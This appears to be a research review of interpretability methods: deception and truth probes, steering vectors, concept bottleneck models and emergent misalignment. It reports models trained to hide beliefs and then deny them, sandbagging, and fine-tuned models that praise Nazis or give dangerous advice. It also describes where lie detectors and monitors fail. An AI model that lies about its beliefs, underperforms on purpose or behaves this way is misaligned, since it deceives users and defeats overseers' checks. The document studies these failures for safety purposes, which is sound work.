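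In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as Gemma switched sides. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even when they made similar claims. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, which need not involve anything like a change of belief. The effect was weaker in a 12B version of Gemma and almost absent in a 4B version.

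The finding comes from only a few conversations, some of them deliberately strange. But it is a serious problem for a monitor that interrupts a conversation when the model represents its own statement as false. People would most want the monitor to work when a conversation has drifted far enough for the model to make false statements, but those statements may then score as true.

### Detecting deception in new settings

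Probes for deception transfer just as unevenly. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained on each new dataset scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations did contain the information, but the role-play probe had learned the wrong direction for extracting it.

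They then divided the role-play activations into 100 principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. They selected components by checking performance on the new dataset, keeping an average of 8 to 15. A probe trained on role-play using only these components scored 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and 0.832 on sandbagging.

A developer usually has no labelled examples from the new setting to guide this choice, so Yoo and Skapars also tried selecting components by their meaning. For each component, a language model read the eight texts with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described how they differed, and rated how well that difference was likely to generalise. Using the 19 top-rated components raised the score from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. The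 first result is some of the most direct evidence that interpretability can improve robustness, since only the descriptions determined which components to keep, but it comes from one model and one source of training data.

Good transfer can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, which the probe may have learned to recognise, so the result is weak evidence that it detects lying.

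### From prompted lies to trained lies

Most tests of lie detectors use models prompted to lie. A model that learned during training to hide something is more worrying, but this case is hard to test fairly because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. A model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it, or might just be repeating a learned response.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that the researchers could check in the models' written reasoning. One model was trained to assume that the user was female. It used feminine forms when it translated a user's sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

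The researchers built a separate detector for each model using lies the model was prompted to tell, then tested it on lies the model had learned to tell in training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
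|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Given a random lie and a random honest answer, both probes still scored the lie higher about 75% of the time (an AUROC of 0.75). Part of the failure came from the cut-off score for calling an answer a lie, which the researchers had set using ordinary answers. A monitor therefore needs both a direction and a cut-off that transfer.

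The causes also differed between detectors. Cooney and colleagues used prompts to produce the same behaviour as in the models that hid the user's gender. The probe on the answer itself was still close to chance, so it could not reliably detect this kind of lie even without the training. The probe on the reply to "did you lie?" scored 0.85 with the prompts, which suggests that training the model to lie weakened this probe.

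A language model that read the written reasoning did much better, scoring 0.82. The comparison favours that model because the researchers kept only cases in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though the detectors may be useful alongside other checks.

### When the text gets longer

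A probe can fail even if the model still encodes the concept in the same way. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A plain linear probe missed 13.69% of short harmful requests, but 99.13% of harmful requests that came with large amounts of computer code.

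This probe averages its scores across all tokens. Suppose a score above 0 counts as harmful, and an input contains a harmful request of 100 tokens, each scoring 10, and 100,000 tokens of harmless code, each scoring −1. The average is about −0.99, so the probe classifies the whole input as harmless, even though every token in the request scored above 0.

The researchers' preferred design instead takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, giving more weight to the important ones. After training only on short texts, it missed 3.03% of the long requests and raised false alarms on 1.23% of long harmless ones. The concept had transferred to long texts, but the plain probe had diluted its signal. Changing how the readings are combined can therefore fix a failure that looks like a change in the concept's encoding.

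### Do sparse-autoencoder features transfer better?

A sparse autoencoder might help with these problems. If each of its features represents one concept, a probe that uses a few relevant features should have less opportunity to learn accidental details than a probe on the raw activations.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, the researchers trained probes on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between positive and negative examples, and compared them with probes that used the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B directly.

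To avoid crediting autoencoders with lucky wins, one study simulated a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Adding autoencoder probes to the list slightly lowered the final score on average. It did not help when training examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. When the training data contained wrong labels, the autoencoder probes did worse in a direct comparison.

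They also generally did worse than ordinary probes on eight tasks with distribution shift, where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language or by naming cartoon characters instead of historical figures. Google DeepMind also reported negative results for sparse autoencoders in 2025.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether irrelevant features caused the problem. In one task, a probe trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences was tested on sentences in another language. Of its eight features, one responded to mentions of living rooms and another to materials for scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by relevance, and the researchers kept only the top one. This raised the AUROC by just 0.024, and by 0.052 on a task about logical entailment. Irrelevant features therefore explain some of the problem,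 but a relevant feature can also fail to respond when the concept appears in an unfamiliar form. Some features respond to the same idea in several languages, but a feature's English description doesn't show whether it does.

These experiments tested only whether features make better detectors, and autoencoders may still be useful for finding concepts that nobody has labelled.

### How reliably do directions change behaviour?

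A probe can detect a concept that the model doesn't use. Researchers therefore test a direction's influence by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. If the direction represents politeness, for example, adding it should make the output more polite in every setting.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that steering often generalised well to new prompts, but for several concepts it failed after a reasonable change of wording. It was also unreliable on familiar prompts, and its effect on a given input could depend heavily on spurious biases. Steering tended to carry over better when the model already behaved similarly in the two settings, but this similarity was only a rough predictor.

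Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven produced directions that moved behaviour the intended way on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often reversed. The seven directions for the same behaviour also frequently pointed different ways.

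A common way to compute a steering direction is to take the difference in activations between an example with the behaviour and one without it, then average over many pairs. Steering worked better when these differences pointed in similar directions and when examples with and without the behaviour formed well-separated groups. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that the same two properties predict success. If half the differences point along (1, 0) and half along (0, 1), the average lies at 45 degrees to both and represents neither well. If half point along (1, 0) and half along (−1, 0), the average is zero. Developers can measure both properties before they use a direction, and differences that point in dissimilar directions suggest that the behaviour has no single direction.

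The direction that best detects a concept may also be a poor choice for steering. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, domain-specific directions raised the probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one by about 5% on average, while the general truth direction lowered it by about 7%. They suggest the general direction may be a blend of domain-specific ones that is useful to an observer but that the model itself doesn't use. The test may also have disadvantaged the general direction, because it included information about sycophancy that was irrelevant to factual questions.

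Lampinen and colleagues found that steering a model along the same direction sometimes changed its answers in opposite ways at different points in one conversation.

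## Do shared concepts help people understand a model?

The argument that shared concepts make models easier to understand depends on stable labels for the directions that represent those concepts. If steering along one direction can change a model's answers in opposite ways within a single conversation, the direction's label does little to help a person predict what the model will do.

According to this argument, people have less to learn about a model that reuses the same concepts everywhere. Someone who knows what 112 bird attributes mean can read an explanation for any of 200 species. Once people have checked that a "red wings" score tracks red wings in one photo archive, they should be able to rely on it in the next. Explanations in familiar terms should also let people predict the model's answers and correct its mistakes.

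Knab and colleagues add that concepts help with debugging. If a model mistakes a living room for a bedroom, a developer can see whether it detected a bed that wasn't there or detected the right concepts but misclassified the room.

### How many concepts can people take in?

Knab and colleagues point out that a list of concepts has to be complete enough for the task but short enough for people to inspect. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) looked for the limit on the number of concepts in a study of 125 people recruited online. Participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts in each image when the explanation used eight, but only 56.8% when it used 32. Most wanted no more than 32.

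Many models exceed that limit. The usual bird models have 112 concepts, and some of the ImageNet models had 4,589. Designers can keep a long list and let each prediction use only a few of its concepts, but Knab and colleagues found few systematic comparisons of ways to do this.

A short list of concepts can leave out information that the task requires. Alshami and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models on PartImageNet, a dataset with 158 classes and 40 concepts for parts of objects. A classifier given the true concepts identified the class about 12% of the time. Models with hard (0 or 1) concepts scored 9% to 10%, but models with soft (continuous) concepts scored 71% to 75%, almost as high as an ordinary network (77%). Most of the soft models' accuracy must have come from information that the 40 names don't describe. A person who read their scores as "present" or "absent" would get a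 short explanation that could not account for most of the correct answers.

### Does a score match its name?

Alshami and colleagues' *CBM-Bench* includes several tests of whether concepts match their names. They applied it to six kinds of bottleneck model trained on concept labels, using bird photographs and two datasets with outlined object parts. Most of the models predicted at least 95% of the concept labels correctly.

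The spatial grounding test measures how much of the evidence for a concept comes from the right part of the image. The researchers mapped this evidence with three standard methods. The table shows the range across the six models.

| Mapping method | Birds | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26–40% | 11–17% | 6–7% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 53–68% | 20–23% | 8–10% |
| Input × gradient | 22–29% | 11–12% | 5–6% |

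High concept accuracy clearly doesn't guarantee good grounding, but the exact grounding scores mean little. On birds, the scores depended more on the mapping method than on the model, and changing the method also changed how the models ranked. One model came last with Guided Grad-CAM and tied for first with input × gradient. Small parts also lower the score, because a map spread evenly over the image scores only the fraction that the part covers. The conclusion that accuracy doesn't guarantee grounding is more secure for birds, because Saralajew and colleagues found similar problems by blurring parts of the bird, without using maps.

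Models with hard concepts scored higher on purity, meaning that each concept more clearly matched a single score. They also had almost no information leakage. If the true "red wings" label supplies 5% of the information needed to identify a species and the model's score supplies 8%, the extra 3% counts as leakage.

This test averages over individual concepts, so it can miss leakage spread across many scores. Forty scores could each leak very little and still together identify the class. That may be why Alshami and colleagues suggest that high concept accuracy limits leakage in soft models, even though those models far exceeded the 12% that the true PartImageNet concepts could support.

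One measure combines grounding, purity and leakage to estimate how risky it is to correct a model's concepts. Hard models had lower risk by this measure but were often less accurate. The measure is a rule of thumb and doesn't count corrections that actually went wrong.

Names are harder to check when a model finds its own concepts. Alshami and colleagues compared two automatic measures of whether such a concept has a single meaning. The first has an AI model describe the image patches that activate the concept most strongly, then checks how much the descriptions vary. The second groups the patches by appearance. Two designs based on sparse autoencoders were among the worst on the first measure and the best on the second. Both measures agreed somewhat with people's judgements, the second more closely. A claim that one model's concepts are easier to name can therefore depend on which measure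 is used.

### Does the name hold for other data?

Researchers can also name the concepts in a trained network by running it on a separate set of labelled images. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether the choice of images matters by explaining the same scene-recognition network twice, once with each of two datasets that have labelled objects, ADE20k and Pascal.

The explanation for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink when the researchers used ADE20k, but consisted of "plaything" and "road" when they used Pascal. They also labelled 123 of the network's units with each dataset, and 60 received very different names. One was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The network was the same both times, so these differences came entirely from the data used to explain it.

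They also computed a direction from each dataset for each of 32 concepts. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, although most detected the concept well in their own dataset. This is weaker evidence than the changed names, because Ying and colleagues showed that directions with a low cosine similarity can still give almost identical readings.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend explaining a network with images similar to its training data. That should make the concept names more reliable for familiar inputs, but a name checked in one domain can't be assumed to apply in another. Probes for truth and deception in language models also can't be assumed to work outside the domain where they were checked.

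An explanation can also name relevant concepts and still misdescribe how the network works. One explained a "bathroom" prediction by the presence of a toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that all five were harder for a model to learn than "bathroom" itself, so a network probably doesn't identify bathrooms by first detecting these objects.

Concepts also didn't help people much in predicting a model's answers. Participants who saw explanations with eight concepts predicted the output correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those who saw example images instead. Individual scores varied widely, so Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that concepts offered little or no advantage.

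### Corrections without people

Many tests of "human intervention" involve no humans. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model describes an image in words and then classifies the description. A script added one concept typical of the correct class to each description, which raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the classes the model most often got wrong. But choosing the concept required knowing the correct class, and a person who knew that wouldn't need the model.

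*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a more informative test, in which a script raised the scores of all the concepts labelled as present in an image. The researchers repeated the test after shuffling the concept names among the scores, and concluded that the benefit of raising the scores depended on the names being correct.

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, studied when corrections help by inventing a task whose true rule they knew. Models sorted drawings of robots into two types, Glorps and Drents, using features such as head and foot shape. An ordinary network was right 88% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of a plain concept bottleneck model after corrections by a perfect source and by a simulated expert who judges each concept correctly 80% of the time.

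| Concepts corrected per robot | Complete list, perfect source | Complete list, 80% expert | Incomplete list, perfect source | Incomplete list, 80% expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Up to 1 | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.5% | 81.8% |
| Up to 3 | 91.8% | 86.6% | 84.5% | 81.8% |
| All | 92.0% | 86.0% | 85.7% | 80.5% |

With a complete list, one perfect correction was enough to clearly beat the ordinary network, because the procedure began with the concepts most likely to change the answer. With the 80% expert, further corrections lowered accuracy because the expert also replaced correct concepts with wrong ones.

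With the incomplete list, the bottleneck model never performed as well as the ordinary network. The list covered only six of the ten foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four. No correction could indicate whether those robots had pointed or flat feet. Designs that let other information bypass the concepts didn't outperform the ordinary network after corrections either.

Corrections did the most harm when AI had supplied the concept labels. When CLIP labelled the concepts in the training data, the plain model's accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6% after a perfect source corrected every concept. Skirzyński and colleagues then replaced each score with the model's own yes-or-no answer, so that no concept switched between present and absent, and accuracy fell by a similar amount. The model's predictions had depended on small differences between the scores, which any correction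 erased.

An average accuracy of 80% also doesn't show that someone can correct a model well. The simulated expert and a language model both judged about 80% of concepts correctly, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the possible gain and the language model's only 11%. The language model did no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

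The same researchers tested whether concepts could reduce people's work. Models checked completed sudoku grids against 27 rules, one for each row, column and block, and referred uncertain cases to a person. At a target accuracy of 99%, a plain bottleneck model could decide 79.8% of the grids by itself, compared with 2.6% for an ordinary network. However, the task suits concepts unusually well because the 27 rules fully determine the answer.

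The bottleneck model did worse on blurry images because small errors add up. If each of the 27 rule detectors is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 24% of grids will have at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁷). If each is wrong 3% of the time, 56% will. On the blurry images, the model could decide only 58.8% of grids without help. Having a person check up to three rules on each uncertain grid raised this to 70.6%, or 66.6% after subtracting the work of checking.

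### When people make the corrections

People don't correct a model's concepts as thoroughly as scripts do. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies in which participants could change a model's concepts with sliders. In one, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images. In the other, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model.

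Seven of the dermatology participants made 93 changes in total, but only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. Participants who made changes were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

Furby and colleagues suggest that changing concepts helped participants judge how far to trust the model. On images where participants changed a concept, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6% of the time, close to its accuracy of 70%. On images where they changed none, they agreed 81.8% of the time. But participants may have changed concepts on the images where they already doubted the diagnosis, which would produce the same pattern.

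In the blackjack study, seeing the concepts significantly improved people's play, but changing them produced no significant further gain. Changing the concepts did make people agree with the model more often, though Furby and colleagues warn that some of this agreement was misplaced trust. They also found that people often made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's answer, perhaps because the model weighted the concepts differently than people would have.

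*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* reports the largest trials, with 705 participants. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and another told apart two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four levels of help.

| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
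|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and six concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

Seeing the concepts raised accuracy by only two or three points over seeing the answer alone, and neither difference was statistically significant. Someone who accepted every answer from the model would have scored 80%.

Concepts were more useful when the model was wrong about an email. People who saw only the model's answer were right on 55% of these emails, and people who also saw the concepts were right on 68%. This is the best evidence from these trials that an explanation helps people notice a mistake, although the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047).

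People were more likely to change concepts the model had got wrong than those it had got right, but they missed most of the errors. On sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. On emails, they changed 22% and 9%. Email concepts such as "time pressure" are more subjective than a striped chest, and changing them did not improve accuracy.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When they were excluded, that group's accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, significantly higher than that of people shown only the answer. The people who used the feature may have been more motivated. The researchers doubt that this explains the whole difference, because excluding the equivalent people in the email trial had no effect. But motivation could matter more in an unfamiliar task, and when participants are dropped from only one group, random assignment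 no longer makes the groups comparable.

Using the feature may also have lowered people's opinion of the model. Participants who changed concepts were less likely than those who saw only the answer to agree that the model could outperform a novice. The model did outperform the unaided participants on sparrows, 80% to 73%, so the lower opinion was not necessarily better informed.

### Concepts that people don't have yet

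All these explanations used human concepts, but the concepts that transfer best may have no names. Image classifiers can share useful patterns that people cannot see, and CLIP is robust even though its directions mix many concepts. Restricting a model to familiar concepts could therefore make it less robust, but people would be unable to follow its decisions if it used unfamiliar ones.

One reply is that people can learn some of a machine's concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess far better than any human. Machine and human concepts overlap considerably in chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human concepts from the program's activations, although AlphaZero had never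 seen a human game. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts outside this overlap.

1. They found positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve ideas that the program had learned late in training.
2. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences it had considered. They searched for a concept direction with few nonzero entries that gave a higher reading along the preferred sequence at every step.
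3. They tested whether the concept was teachable. An earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept studied some of these positions, then tried others. It learned more from them than from random positions from AlphaZero's games.
4. They tested whether the concept was new by trying to rebuild its direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in games between human grandmasters. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match.

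Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed the screening. Most failed because the researchers had no suitable student, which had to be an earlier version of the program that agreed with AlphaZero on fewer than 20% of the positions. The low pass rate therefore doesn't mean that people could learn only 2% of the program's concepts.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same three or four concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were.

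| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and together they went from 25% to 47% correct. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample was so small. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, the gains and losses imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice that, so it probably wasn't chance.

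It is less certain that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. The researchers acknowledge that the players may have learned only to look for strange moves. The experiment with earlier versions of AlphaZero included a comparison with random positions, but the experiment with grandmasters did not. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped to separate the two explanations.

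Two puzzles for one AlphaZero concept show why such a concept is hard to name. In the first, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted Black to advance a pawn to chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the defence of Black's king, so White could later sacrifice its queen and still come out ahead. The second puzzle involved a quiet queen move and a pawn sacrifice on the other side of the board. The researchers admit that the connection between the two isn't obvious.

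The grandmasters' improvement therefore supports only part of the interpretability claim. They became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, but nobody gained a named concept that they could look up in an explanation or correct when it was wrong. The method also required learners with enough expertise to understand the examples. Asking every radiologist in a hospital to study dozens of cases for each unnamed feature in an X-ray model would be impractical, though the effort might be worthwhile for a feature that reveals tumours doctors usually miss.

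## Can sharing concepts spread errors from one domain to another?

A concept that a model reuses everywhere gives people less to learn, but it also lets a single fault affect more of the model's answers. Suppose 20 bird species depend on the concept "red wings", and each detector has a 5% chance of failing when the photographs change. With a separate, independent detector for each species, one will fail on average, and there is a 64% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.95²⁰). With one shared detector, there is a 5% chance of a failure that affects all 20 species. The expected number of affected species is the same, but sharing makes failures rarer and larger. It also makes them easier to fix, because one repair covers every species.

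Training can introduce faults that spread in this way too, and the most striking case comes from language models.

### From insecure code to harmful advice

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples of one task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, although developers expect fine-tuning to change little beyond the trained task. The model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

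Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold kept gibberish out of the count.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment's two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but gave the user a legitimate reason to ask for it, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that the second control was harmless because bad intentions aren't needed to explain the answers. Someone who hides flaws in a customer's software is probably dishonest in other ways, but writing flawed code for a class is no sign of dishonesty.

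The second control now seems less conclusive. When Dubiński and colleagues added similar classroom wording to the test questions, models trained on the classroom version gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time for GPT-4o but 7.1% for the later GPT-4.1.

The size of the effect also depends on the questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, but only 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). Betley and colleagues also found rates of about 50% for GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, according to Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*.

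### The toxic persona feature

Researchers at OpenAI looked for the features that carried the effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first showed that code wasn't special. Training GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance also made it broadly misaligned. They then searched for the cause in four steps:

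1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations.
2. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and picked out 1,000 features whose average activation had risen.
3. They added each of these features to the original model's activations and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
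4. They read the texts that activated these ten features most strongly.

The most influential feature, named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to speech by morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Subtracting the features from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment, which is evidence that the features help cause it.

Their explanation is that GPT-4o had already learned to represent such characters from its original training text. The fine-tuning rewards only bad answers about code or health, and strengthening that representation makes those answers more likely. But it also affects answers on many other subjects, so those get worse too.

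Repairs also spread between domains. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and retrained it for 35 steps, using about 120 examples. Retraining on secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, and retraining on correct health advice, a different domain, lowered it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not quite returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

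Later work gives reasons to distrust such quick recoveries. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that 40 examples of good financial advice were enough to realign a misaligned model, which then seemed to resist further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. The study used a different model and different data from Wang and colleagues, so it does not overturn the OpenAI result, but it shows that length can produce a similar pattern.

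Retraining may also hide the problem from standard tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when a prompt told it to format them as Python strings. That rate is low, but the gap was much larger when they mixed the two kinds of data from the start. With 20% insecure code, the model was misaligned in under 0.4% of answers to the standard questions and 22.3% of answers with the Python prompt.

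### Finding the fault early

Because a few features produced so much of the effect, Wang and colleagues could detect it before it showed in the model's answers. When they trained models on mixtures of good and bad data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score did not rise until 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Among the models they examined, the rise in this feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others.

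A developer might not need to know what to look for. When Wang and colleagues compared activations on the training examples instead of the 44 test questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features whose activation had risen most. A person reading descriptions of those 100 features could have become suspicious. Confirming that the features caused misalignment still required questions that brought out the behaviour.

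### Removing a concept during training

A feature that people can identify is also one they can try to block. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from the activations while the model trains. If v is an unwanted direction with length 1, each activation h becomes

h − (v·h)v

For example, if v is (0, 1), removing it changes an activation of (3, 4) to (3, 0). The model can't use the direction to fit the training data, so it has to learn the narrow behaviour another way. After training, the developer stops removing the direction.

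According to Drake and Eberstadt, this cut emergent misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. But Nadaf notes that the method finds its directions by comparing the original model with a misaligned version, so someone must produce that version first. A person must also interpret the directions for each model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, add that nobody has shown that the method works beyond the two models in the original tests.

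Blocking a concept can also remove more than the developer intended. Nadaf removed a small group of persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B throughout training on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Part of that loss follows from the scoring, because Nadaf measured both results on the same alignment scale. The experiment doesn't show whether the removed directions represented misalignment in particular or the ability to play any bad character.

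A softer approach is to penalise unwanted features instead of removing them. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified harmful features using bad financial advice, then added a penalty whenever training strengthened them. Across six domains, this reduced misalignment by 93% on average, while performance on the trained task fell by about 4%. The same features worked in all six domains, which is good evidence that the domains share them. However, misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers.

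The details of the intervention also matter. Drake and Eberstadt trained models on bad medical advice while pushing their activations away from the persona direction. This raised misalignment from about 19% to 28% in a model with 32 billion parameters, and from about 24% to 50% in one with 7 billion. They think training compensates for the push. Suppose fitting the training data requires a value of 3 along the direction, and the push subtracts 2. The model must then learn to produce 5, and it keeps producing 5 when the push stops.

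Developers can also reduce misalignment without relying on a named concept. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that keeping the model's outputs close to those of the original model cut misalignment by about 95%, as did a method based on persona directions. But keeping the outputs close also stopped the model from learning harmless tasks that departed too far from its usual behaviour.

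### How often does it happen?

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but insecure code caused it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping training early helped. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, an earlier version of the model had learned at least 90% of the task without becoming broadly misaligned. Training on bad medical advice misaligned all 12 models, and stopping early could not prevent this without leaving more than a tenth of the task unlearned.

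In Nadaf's smaller model, the original contrast between the two kinds of insecure code disappeared. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on ordinary insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the classroom version.

The largest recent comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), covers eight open models and 13 training datasets. It measures eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. Each score is the change after fine-tuning as a share of the largest possible increase, so a behaviour that rises from 20% to 60% of answers scores 0.5. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Some of the Ministral result may reflect a general loss of ability, and the Qwen score may be low only because the fine-tuning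 method left much of the model's network unchanged.

They found no clear relation between susceptibility and size. This conflicts with Schreiber and Goldstein less than it seems to, because all eight models were below 200 billion parameters and most of the datasets contained something other than insecure code. The two newest models were the least susceptible, but the trend did not hold across the other six.

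### Does one persona explain it?

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a different explanation, that fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. One of Schreiber and Goldstein's results fits this, since models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. But Wang and colleagues found just as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so losing safety training can't be the whole cause.

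Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) present a stronger challenge in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each test question was from the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were simply told to be evil showed no such pattern on average. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict which questions would get misaligned answers.

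Li and colleagues also tested whether different datasets produce the same misalignment direction. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were not (−0.04). When they removed a medical-advice model's own misalignment direction, its misaligned answers fell from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.28%. Li and colleagues conclude that misalignment spreads by similarity to the training data and that the model has not acquired a general evil persona.

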